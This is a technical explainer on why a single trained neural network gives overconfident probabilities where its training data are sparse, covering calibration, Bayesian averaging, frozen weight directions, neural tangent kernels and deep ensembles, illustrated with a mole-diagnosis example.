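# Why a single trained network is overconfident where its training data are thin

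## What do a network's probabilities mean, and what is a poorly covered region?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. It has adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training starts from random weights (the initialisation) and changes them step by step until the network's answers fit a set of labelled examples. Users commonly read the network's highest probability as its confidence, meaning the chance that its answer is right. This reading can be reliable for inputs that resemble the training examples, but it is much less reliable for inputs that resemble few or none of them. On those inputs, confidence often exceeds the rate of correct answers, a fault called overconfidence.

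Suppose a hospital trains two networks to sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant. The networks have the same design, learn from the same 50,000 photographs, and each label 95% of a separate set of test photographs correctly. They differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A doctor then submits a photograph of a mole on the sole of a foot, a place that hardly appears in the training set. One network gives a 97% probability to malignant, and the other gives 97% to benign. Whenever the networks split this way, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such photographs is 50%, although their confidence is 97%. A doctor with only one of the networks would see its 97% and not know that the other disagreed.

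### From weights to probabilities

The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential turns every logit into a positive number, and the division makes the results add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

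With two classes, one logit is enough, and the softmax reduces to the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 3.48 gives 0.97 and −3.48 gives 0.03. So the two mole networks computed logits of about +3.5 and −3.5 for the same photograph.

Neither formula includes the number of similar examples the network saw in training. Both also exclude any answer outside the list. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this restriction the closed set assumption, under which a model of cats and dogs works as if the world contained only those two animals.

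Training requires a measure of how badly the current weights fit the examples. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all training examples of −ln p(y|x,θ), where x is the input, y is its correct label and θ is all the weights. An example adds 0.03 to the loss if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, but 3.51 if it gives 0.97 to the wrong one of two labels. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero.

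### Where the loss makes the output a probability

Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 100 training photographs, 80 of which show malignant moles. It has to give all of them the same probability p of malignancy. Its average loss on the group is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at the true frequency, p = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. At p = 0.97, the loss would be 0.73. More generally, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the cross-entropy reaches its minimum in expectation only when the network's output matches the true conditional probabilities. Losses with this property are called "proper".

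Real training only partly meets the conditions of that result. One condition is that the network can represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example where this condition fails. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs with label 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 on the left, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 on the right. Logistic regression cannot follow those steps because its logit is a straight-line function of the input, and minimising the cross-entropy leaves its probabilities badly wrong.

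Deep networks are far more flexible, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough for these networks. If no smooth adjustment of the trained network's outputs could reduce its loss on new data by much, the outputs are close to the observed frequencies, even when the network is far from the true function. On a small training set, a network can reach a low training loss while its loss on new data stays high. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain the poor probabilities of an earlier generation of image classifiers.

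"In expectation" means averaged over the inputs as they occur in the data, so each part of the input space counts in proportion to its share. This weighting matters most for the mole on the foot. Suppose soles of feet make up one photograph in a thousand, half of those moles are malignant, and the network assigns all of them a 97% probability of malignancy. The error adds about 1.08 to the average loss within that group, but only about 0.001 to the average loss over all photographs. In a region with no training examples, the network's outputs have no effect on the training loss.

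Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) face the same limit in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which presents a theory of why language models often give sound probabilities. Their argument requires a property of the whole training distribution to hold on individual test sets too, which they consider plausible if each test set is a "reasonably-sized sub-distribution" of the training data. A poorly covered region is a part of the input space with few or no training examples, so it does not meet this condition, and the loss constrains the network's output there weakly or not at all.

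### Gaps, rare subgroups and distant inputs

Some poorly covered regions are gaps between clusters of examples. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set of cats and dogs that lacks certain breeds, leaving gaps surrounded by examples of similar animals. The mole collection might contain close-ups from a clinic's magnifying camera and phone pictures taken at arm's length, with nothing in between. Training would constrain the network's output on both sides of that gap but not within it.

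Rare subgroups have only a few training examples. In another of Valdenegro-Toro's illustrations, a network trained on 100 dogs and one cat does well on dogs but fails on many cats. A network can fit its few rare examples perfectly and still have the wrong rule for the rest of the subgroup. The direction of the error is often predictable. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) reports that classifiers assign too much probability to the typical class when the input comes from a rare one, which makes them both inaccurate and overconfident on those inputs. It also finds more miscalibration on inputs that are unusual in themselves.

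Other inputs lie far outside the training data. A network that has learned a sine curve only from inputs between −π and π has examples on only one side of the input 10, so they don't determine its output there. Similarly, given a photograph of a carpet, the mole network will still divide its probability between benign and malignant.

The common term "out-of-distribution" covers both the gaps and the distant inputs. Researchers divide it into near and far cases, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that the near ones are harder to detect because they are easily confused with familiar data. Rare subgroups belong to the distribution, so a test set from the same source as the training data will include a few of their members. It will include hardly anything from a gap and no distant inputs. Whatever the network's accuracy on that test set, it could behave in almost any way on out-of-distribution inputs.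 Nemani, Biggio and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) that trained networks tend to make large errors on inputs from a substantially different distribution.

### Calibration, and what an average can hide

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

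P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. With a finite test set nobody can check this at every value of p. The usual substitute, the expected calibration error, sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in it:

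ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

A low score does not guarantee that a network is useful. A network that ignored the photograph and always reported the overall share of malignant moles would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish malignant moles from benign ones. The score also depends on which inputs the test set contains, and in what proportions.

A mole network could report a confidence of 0.95 on all 10,000 photographs in a test set, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 show soles of feet. Suppose it is right on 9,445 of the ordinary ones (95.4%) and 55 of the soles (55%). It is then right on 9,500 overall, exactly 95%, so its expected calibration error is zero even though its confidence on soles is 40 percentage points too high.

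The fault doesn't show in the score because the rare region carries only 1% of the weight, and slight underconfidence on the ordinary photographs cancels what remains. Without the cancellation, the score would still be only 0.004. The maximum calibration error, which reports the worst bin instead of the average, doesn't reveal the fault either, because the soles share their bin with everything else.

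Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, constructed an example of the cancelling effect. They generated data in three clusters and set the true logit one unit above the model's logit in the first, equal to it in the second and one unit below it in the third. Where the model's probability is 0.5, the true frequencies are therefore 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. The overall calibration plot looked nearly perfect, but plotting the clusters separately revealed large errors. Their method for finding such regions groups inputs with similar errors without knowing the clusters, and its estimates of the local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

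That data was artificial and two-dimensional, which made regions easy to find. In real data, a badly calibrated region may not match any label or category that a tester would think to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that calibration often varied with the kind of input, though for some combinations of model and benchmark the error was in much the same direction across inputs.

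These tests all require labelled examples from the region in question, and for gaps and distant inputs there may be none. Extrapolating from calibration on familiar data is unsafe. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe it as a weak predictor of behaviour once the inputs shift.

### One set of weights, or all the plausible ones

Both mole networks fitted the training data, and each reported what its own weights implied. Those weights are a point estimate, a single fixed set that the network uses as if it were the only one the data allow. Minimising the cross-entropy alone gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. The maximum a posteriori estimate also takes into account a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each set of weights was before any data came in:

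θ̂ = argmin_θ [ −log p(θ) − Σ_n log p(y_n|x_n,θ) ]

A bell-shaped prior centred on zero turns the first term into weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The prior changes which weights training selects, but training still produces only one set. This leaves out the many other sets of weights that can explain finite training data equally well, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) stress in *Deep Ensembles*.

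Bayesian statistics keeps all of them. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the fit to the training data D and yields the posterior p(θ|D), which says how plausible each set of weights is once the data are in. The predictive distribution averages the answers of all sets, each weighted by its plausibility:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The first factor under the integral is an ordinary network's output for weights θ. A point estimate replaces the second factor with a spike at θ̂. This changes the prediction little on an input where all plausible weights give nearly the same answer, but a lot for a mole on the sole of the foot, where the two mole networks disagree. If those two networks were the only plausible ones, and equally so, the predictive distribution would give malignant a probability of (0.97 + 0.03)/2 = 0.5.

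As the data grow without limit, the posterior narrows and this kind of doubt disappears, provided the new data also cover the region in question. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for real networks, because it runs over every possible setting of millions of weights. Practical methods average over a limited number of weight sets, such as those from an ensemble of separately trained networks.

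### Two reasons for an answer of 0.5

An averaged probability of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Benign and malignant moles of this kind may look the same in a photograph, so that even someone who knew the true relation between image and diagnosis could do no better. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The relation may instead be clear, but the data do not establish what it is. Suitable examples would reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

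The standard way to separate them uses entropy, H[p] = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y), which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes the entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when each has half. For M sets of weights with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average p̄, the total splits as

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σ_m H[p_m] + mutual information

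The first term on the right is the average doubt within each prediction. It stands for the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the correct weights were known, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. The mutual information is the rest. It measures how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weights are correct, and it stands for the epistemic part. It is never negative, and it is zero when all the predictions agree. Whether the two terms deserve these names in every case is open to dispute, but the arithmetic is simple:

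| Probability of "malignant" | Average | Total entropy (nats) | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two models: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| The two mole networks: 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.135 | 0.558 |
| One mole network alone: 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. When both models give 0.5, both predictions indicate that the photograph is ambiguous, and the mutual information is zero. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats (0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(1/0.1)), and the remaining 0.368 nats, rounded to 0.37, come entirely from the disagreement between the models. Labelled examples of similar moles could show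 which model is right in the second case, but more photographs of the same quality would not help in the first.

The last row shows the situation of the doctor with one network. The mutual information is zero because there is only one prediction to average, and it would be zero for any photograph, including the one of the carpet. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) treats this zero as structural for a baseline model with a single set of weights, meaning that it follows from the formula and does not indicate how well the training data covered the input.

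## Why does the training data leave the output undecided where it is thin?

The cause is easiest to see in a linear model, which has one weight per input feature. Its score, f(x) = w·x, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Two features might describe each mole photograph: x₁ for how irregular the mole's border is, and x₂ for how ridged the surrounding skin is, as on the sole of a foot. If no training photograph shows ridged skin, x₂ is zero throughout the training set, and every training input lies along the direction (1,0).

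### A weight that training never moves

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the squared error ½(w·x − y)² on an input x with target y, one step is

w ← w − η (w·x − y) x

where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The bracket is a single number, so the step adds a multiple of the input x to the weights. When x is (1,0), only the first weight changes.

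A linear model starts with weights (0.2, 0.5) and trains on one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. Its initial score is 0.2, so the error is −0.8 and the first step moves the weights to (0.28, 0.5). The second weight never changes because the example's second input is 0. The weights eventually reach (1, 0.5), which fits the example exactly, while the score at (0, 3) stays at 1.5 throughout. Any starting weights (a, b) end at (1, b), which gives a score of 3b at (0, 3). A run that starts with b = −0.8 therefore fits the training data just as well but gives −2.4 at that point.

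Classifiers behave the same way. Their score is a logit, their labels are 0 or 1, and a step on the cross-entropy (also called the logistic loss when there are two classes) is

w ← w − η (σ(w·x) − y) x

Only the bracket differs. With a malignant example at (2,0) and a benign one at (−1,0), every step still leaves the second weight alone. The first weight now grows forever, because a larger value always lowers the loss a little further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that when a linear score can separate the classes, the weights after t steps are

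w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

ŵ depends only on the data, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the example, ŵ is (1,0) and b is part of ρ. At an input such as (1,3), the growing term eventually exceeds 3b, but slowly, because it grows with log t, which is only about 14 when t is a million. At (0,3), the growing term is zero, so the score is 3b however long training lasts.

Training on small random batches does not change this, because those steps also add multiples of training inputs. An intercept adds a trained constant to the score at (0,3) but leaves the 3b in place. Optimisers such as Adam are the exception, because they rescale the step for each weight separately. If the training inputs lay along (2,1), Adam's first step would change both weights by about the same amount, moving them off that line. Soudry and colleagues note that such methods change which solution training selects.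 The weights then move in the missing direction, but there is still no example to show where they should go.

### The spread across runs

When a model has more features (d) than training examples (n), at least d − n directions are perpendicular to every training input. Advani and Saxe (2017) call these directions a "frozen subspace" in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, because the weights along them keep their starting values however long training runs.

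Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the resulting spread across runs in closed form. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, assumed linearly independent, and let the vector y hold their targets. The matrix P_N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X removes from any vector the part that lies along the training inputs and keeps the rest. Training on squared error to convergence, from starting weights w₀, ends at

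w_∞ = P_N w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The second term is the same in every run. Only the first depends on the start, and it adds x·P_N w₀ to the score at an input x. If the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α, the variance of the score across runs is therefore

Var f(x) = α² ‖P_N x‖²

In the mole example, P_N leaves (0,3) unchanged, so the variance there is 9α². It maps (1,0) to zero, so all runs give the same output there. The input (1,3) also has a variance of 9α², because its first feature adds nothing to the variance.

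The targets do not appear in the formula, so relabelling every training photograph would change the average prediction but not the spread. The spread depends only on where the inputs lie and on α, which the developer chooses.

Young checked the formula on a regression problem with 60 features and 20 examples. For each of eleven values of α between about 0.03 and 10, Young used gradient descent to train 256 models from different starting weights, and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance ranged over a factor of 100,000, and the median relative error of the formula was 1.9%. An exact formula would typically show about the same error, because a variance estimated from 256 random draws is uncertain even after averaging over ten repeats.

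Twenty examples leave 40 of the 60 directions uncovered. On average, an input that points in a random direction has two-thirds of its squared length in those 40, so its score would depend heavily on the starting weights even though nothing about the input looks unusual. Real data tend to vary along far fewer directions than they have features. Inputs that vary along those same directions have a small P_N x, so runs can agree on familiar photographs even when there are far more weights than examples.

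### Directions with only a few examples

A real collection would probably contain some soles of feet. For a direction v of length one, let s² be the sum over all training inputs of (v·x)². A thousand examples of length one along v give s² = 1,000, a single example gives 1, and none gives 0. (The number s is a singular value of X if v is one of its singular directions, as in the cases below.) With infinitely small steps on the summed squared error, known as gradient flow, the weight along v at time t is

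w_v(t) = e^(−s²t) · (starting value) + (1 − e^(−s²t)) · (fitted value)

Suppose the training data have 1,000 examples in one direction and one example in a perpendicular direction, and training stops at t = 0.1. The value along the first direction falls to e^(−100) of its starting value, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. The value along the second falls only to e^(−0.1), or 90%. It would not reach 1% until t = 4.6, a thousand times as long as the first direction takes.

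Larger steps cannot speed up the thinly covered direction much, because gradient descent becomes unstable in the well-covered direction once the step size η exceeds 2/1,000. At η = 0.001, the well-covered direction reaches its fitted value in one step, while the thinly covered direction takes about 4,600 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting value. Averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it slows both directions by the same factor.

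The numbers are similar for classification. Suppose all the labels are positive, and one run starts with both weights at 0 while another starts with both at 1. At t = 0.1 under the logistic loss, the gap between their weights has shrunk from 1 to 0.03 in the direction with 1,000 examples, but only to 0.98 in the direction with one example.

Longer training replaces the starting value in thinly covered directions with a fitted one, but the fitted value may be poor. Advani and Saxe include random errors with variance σ² in the targets and find that these errors eventually contribute a variance of σ²/s² to the weight, which is σ² for a direction with one example and σ²/1,000 for one with a thousand. Runs on the same data would then agree in the thin direction, but they would all reproduce the error in its single label.

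### Ways to make the runs agree

A developer can remove much of the disagreement without collecting any data. The table shows the final weight for a direction with 1,000 examples, one example or none. Here b is the weight's starting value and y is the value that fits the examples. Weight decay adds ½λw² to the loss, and a penalty towards the start adds ½λ(w − b)².

| Procedure | 1,000 examples | One example | No examples |
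|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, stopped at t = 0.1 | y | 0.10y + 0.90b | b |
| Random start, to convergence | y | y | b |
| Zero start, stopped at t = 0.1 | y | 0.10y | 0 |
| Weight decay with λ = 1, to convergence | 0.999y | 0.5y | 0 |
| Penalty towards the start with λ = 1, to convergence | 0.999y + 0.001b | 0.5y + 0.5b | b |

The well-covered direction ends near y whatever the procedure. Without examples, the procedure supplies the whole answer.

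If the weights start at zero, every run scores 0 at (0,3). As Soudry and colleagues explain, gradient descent on squared error from the origin finds the smallest weights that fit the data. But the weights (1,0), (1,2) and (1,−5) all fit the training example at (1,0), and they score 0, 6 and −15 at (0,3). The training set gives no reason to prefer (1,0). A network with hidden layers also cannot start with all its weights at zero, because its hidden weights would receive no gradient.

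Small starting weights can still be a sensible choice. Advani and Saxe show that when a model has many more weights than examples, its starting weights need to be small for it to have a low average error on new data, because large random values in the frozen directions add noise to every prediction. Zero is also the best guess if the true weights are as likely to be positive as negative. But that is an assumption, and agreement between the runs isn't evidence for it.

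Weight decay reaches the same answer gradually. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested a method that shrinks the weights in the frozen directions, and test error no longer depended on the scale of the starting weights. Ordinary weight decay may not finish before training ends. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies a frozen weight by 0.99995, so 61% of its starting value remains after 10,000 steps.

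A penalty's effect depends on the values it pulls the weights towards, as well as on its strength. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analyse a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. The untrained network's function then still contributes to the final prediction, so the runs continue to differ. They call these differences "procedural variability", to distinguish them from the differences that a new sample of training data would cause.

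In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show how an ensemble can agree without evidence. If a system that learns by trial and error has never received a reward, the networks in its ensemble may all predict zero reward everywhere, including in situations it has never tried. The paper also proves that linear models can keep a justified spread. If each training run adds fresh noise to the targets and pulls the weights towards its own random draw from the prior, the resulting models are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, provided the prior and the noise are normal. In directions without data, their spread is that of the prior, which the modeller must still choose.

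The effect of early stopping depends on the starting weights. If they are random, early stopping preserves disagreement between runs in thinly covered directions, because each run keeps 0.90b from its start. If they are zero, all runs reach the same value, 0.10y, and would reach a larger shared value if training stopped later.

### From linear models to wide networks

A linear model is too rigid to leave some poorly covered regions undecided. Once training has set the first weight, the score at (10,0) is ten times that weight, however far this input lies from the examples, and a gap between two training inputs on the same line is settled too. A network with hidden layers can bend between its examples and beyond them. The argument carries over to such a network if its weights stay close enough to their starting values θ₀ for a linear approximation to hold:

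f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the score at x changes for a small change in each weight. It now does the work that the input x did in the linear model, so training moves the weights only along the gradients of the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced, measures the overlap between the gradients of two inputs:

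Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

A training step on x′ changes the score at x in proportion to the kernel Θ(x, x′). For the linear model, the kernel is x·x′, which is zero for (0,3) and (1,0), so training on one doesn't change the score at the other. For a wide network, a region of input space is poorly covered when the kernel between its points and the training inputs is close to zero.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that the approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, for squared error and a small enough learning rate. The discrepancy shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Each individual weight barely moves, but there are so many of them that together they fit the data. After long training, the score is

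f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) [Y − f₀(X)], with Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

where f₀ is the untrained network, X now stands for the set of training inputs and Y for their targets. The bracket holds the errors of the untrained network on the training inputs. Training corrects these errors, and Q(x) gives the fraction of each correction that carries over to x. Where Q(x) is close to zero, the output of the untrained network remains.

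The variance across runs follows from this formula. Writing C(x, x′) for the covariance between the untrained outputs at two inputs, taken over random starts, it is

Var f(x) = C(x, x) + Q(x) C(X, X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) C(X, x)

With a single training input and untrained outputs of variance 1, the variance after training is 1 + q² − 2qc, where q is the fraction of the correction at the training input that carries over to the other input, and c is the correlation between the untrained outputs at the two inputs. At the training input, q and c are both 1 and the variance is 0. If both fall to 0.5, the variance is 0.75, and if both fall to 0, it is 1, the same as before training. For the linear model, the general formula gives exactly Young's α²‖P_N x‖².

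To test their prediction, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. They recorded the outputs along a line between two training inputs of different classes, a kind of gap that a linear model cannot represent. The mean and variance across the networks matched the prediction throughout training. The resulting distribution resembled a Bayesian posterior but differed noticeably from it. In general, it is not the posterior of any model unless training changes only the last layer.

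At realistic widths the kernel also varies with the seed, which adds a second source of disagreement. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separated the two sources in linearised networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, fitted to points in a plane. The variance due to the untrained function grew with distance from the data, while the variance due to the kernel depended on the angle to the data and peaked about a quarter as high. Subtracting the untrained network's output, a practical substitute for starting at zero, removes the variance due to the untrained function but not the variance due to the kernel, which shrinks in proportion to one over the width.

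Networks also learn rare cases slowly. They learn the directions with large kernel eigenvalues much faster than the others, a tendency that *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calls spectral bias. A thousand nearly identical photographs create an eigenvalue roughly a thousand times that of one isolated photograph, so the earlier calculation for t = 0.1 applies with kernel eigenvalues in place of s².

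### Where the approximation stops holding

The linear approximation gets worse as the training set grows if the network's width stays fixed. It also works better for squared error than for cross-entropy, which most classifiers use. Lee and colleagues found that under cross-entropy some logits grow indefinitely, and the approximation's error can become much larger late in training.

More fundamentally, the gradients must stay nearly constant during training. Researchers call this lazy training, after *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), which showed that it depends on scale as well as width. A two-layer network trained lazily when its starting weights were large, and its error on new 100-dimensional inputs rose with the scale of those weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reproduces a similar experiment with 200 hidden units. When the output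 was multiplied by 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, but when it was multiplied by 0.1, they grew and lined up with the features that generated the data.

Adapting hidden weights to the data in this way is called feature learning, and it cannot happen with a fixed kernel. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes linearised networks as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new examples, is a partial exception. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning stays nearly linear when a penalty keeps the weights close to their original values, but this is not guaranteed without the penalty. When fine-tuning is nearly linear,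 the existing model takes the place of the untrained function f₀, so inputs unrelated to the new examples keep roughly the output they had before.

Feature learning also changes how much trained networks disagree. In the lazy limit, wider networks continue to disagree because the variance of their untrained outputs does not shrink with width. The scaling that allows feature learning at infinite width makes the untrained output zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derive a variance proportional to one over the width under this scaling, and show that stronger feature learning can reduce it further in two-layer networks. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, report the same dependence on width for image and language tasks, using held-out data from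 the same source as the training data. Very wide networks of this kind could therefore also agree where training data are thin. As with a zero start, that agreement would come from the scaling of the output and not from examples.

Some weights keep their exact starting values even when the network learns features. For example, a network with one hidden layer might take a single number x as input and be trained only on inputs between −1 and 1. One of its hidden units might start out computing max(0, x − 2), which the network multiplies by a weight v and adds to the score. The unit outputs zero on every training input, so v has no effect on the loss and receives no gradient. The unit's own weights receive none either, because small changes to them leave its output at zero on all the training inputs. Without weight decay, v and the unit's own weights therefore keep their starting values, however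 much the other units change. At x = 5, the unit adds 3v to the score.

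## Why does a single network report confidence there instead of doubt?

In the linear example, a classifier trained without photographs of ridged skin gives the input (0,3) a logit of 3b, where b is the random starting value of the weight that training never changes. The classifier has learned nothing about such photographs, so it should give a probability of 50%. That would require a logit of zero, and a random b rarely brings 3b close enough.

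### From a random score to a confident answer

Suppose b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In half of all runs, b is then more than 0.674 from zero, so the median size of the logit is about 2.02 and the median confidence is 88%. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the probability of "malignant" averages exactly 50% over the runs. At (0,10), where the logit is 10b, the median confidence is 99.9%, but the average probability of "malignant" is still 50%.

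| Logit | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Runs below 60% confidence | Runs above 95% confidence | Average probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.66 | 0.67 | 31% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 3b | 0.88 | 0.84 | 11% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 10b | 0.999 | 0.95 | 3% | 77% | 0.5 |

A run reports less than 60% confidence only if its logit is between −0.41 and 0.41. This interval is fixed, so fewer runs fall inside it as the logits spread out. The sign of b is unrelated to the diagnosis, so the runs are right half the time on average. Their mean confidence at (0,3) is therefore 34 percentage points too high.

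Most unfamiliar inputs share some features with the training examples, and their scores don't centre on zero. If the covered features of a photograph contribute 2 to the logit and the uncovered one contributes 3b, the most plausible value, b = 0, gives a probability of 88%, but the average over all values of b is only about 72%. So even a point estimate with no randomness in it can be overconfident. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), MacKay argued that a classifier should report the average probability over plausible weights. MacKay called this correction "moderation" and found that it improved performance.

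### Why averaging cannot raise confidence

The same gap appears with any number of classes and any distribution of scores. Suppose M runs give the predictions p₁, …, p_M on one input, with average p̄, and let a be the class that p̄ ranks first. A run's probability for a cannot exceed that run's own highest probability, so

max_k p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(a) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k)

The confidence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean confidence of the single runs, whatever the true labels are. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because confidence is the maximum of the class probabilities and the maximum is a convex function. Wu and Gales (2021) use the same step in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* to compare an ensemble's confidence with the average confidence of its members.

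A statement about accuracy needs an assumption about the labels. Suppose the averaged prediction is calibrated in a strict sense: among all inputs on which the runs give these same predictions, each class k occurs with frequency p̄(k). A run that ranks class a_m first is then right with frequency p̄(a_m), which is at most p̄(a). Therefore

mean accuracy of single runs ≤ confidence of the average ≤ mean confidence of single runs

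A randomly chosen run is therefore, on average, at least as confident as it is accurate. The proof needs more than ordinary calibration of the runs' average prediction, because ordinary calibration pools inputs on which the runs give different sets of predictions, and errors on some of those inputs could cancel errors on others.

For example, three runs might give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, which average 0.65. The third run picks class B with a probability of 0.90, so the mean confidence is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90)/3 = 0.917. If 65% of such inputs belong to class A, the first two runs are right 65% of the time and the third 35%, so the mean accuracy is 0.55. Confidence therefore exceeds accuracy by 0.367, of which 0.267 arises because each run is more confident than the averaged prediction and 0.10 because the third run picks the less likely class.

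The gap between confidence and accuracy can be wider with more classes. If three runs each give 0.90 to a different one of three classes and 0.05 to each of the other two, the average gives each class one third. The runs are then 90% confident but right a third of the time.

Leaving ties aside, the runs' mean confidence equals their accuracy under this assumption exactly when every run ranks the same class first. For example, if three runs give class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, their mean confidence is 0.85. Their averaged prediction also gives class A 0.85, which is their accuracy under the assumption. Individual runs can still be wrong about their own accuracy, since the first is overconfident by 10 points and the third is underconfident by 15.

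For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive an exact relation between overconfidence and disagreement. They score a model by the mean of (y − p)² − p(1 − p), where y is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and p is the model's probability for A. The score is zero for a calibrated model, and among equally accurate forecasts (in terms of squared error) it is higher for the more confident one. With equal weights, their result is

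score of the average = mean score of the runs − 2 × variance of p across the runs

In the three-run example, the variance is 0.152, so if the average scores zero, the runs must have a mean score of 0.303. Conversely, if every run is calibrated, the average scores below zero whenever any two runs differ.

### Is the averaged prediction calibrated?

On familiar data, the effect of averaging depends on how the networks were trained. Rahaman and Thiery tested networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Single networks classified 70.8% of the test images correctly, with an expected calibration error of 9.8%. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 78.4% and reduced the calibration error to 5.9%. They then calibrated each network separately by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number chosen on held-out data. This reduced the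 single networks' calibration error to 2.1%, but the calibration error of their average rose to 13.2% because its confidence was now far too low.

Wu and Gales explain that if an ensemble's members and their average all had the right overall confidence, the average could not be more accurate than the members typically are. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so the members, the average, or both must be miscalibrated. Without any adjustment, their CIFAR-100 ensembles had calibration errors ranging from 1.6% for a modern design to 11.6% for a small, old one.

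Single networks are not always overconfident on familiar data. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports that its image classifiers were often slightly underconfident. Averaging their predictions cannot produce more confidence than the classifiers have on average.

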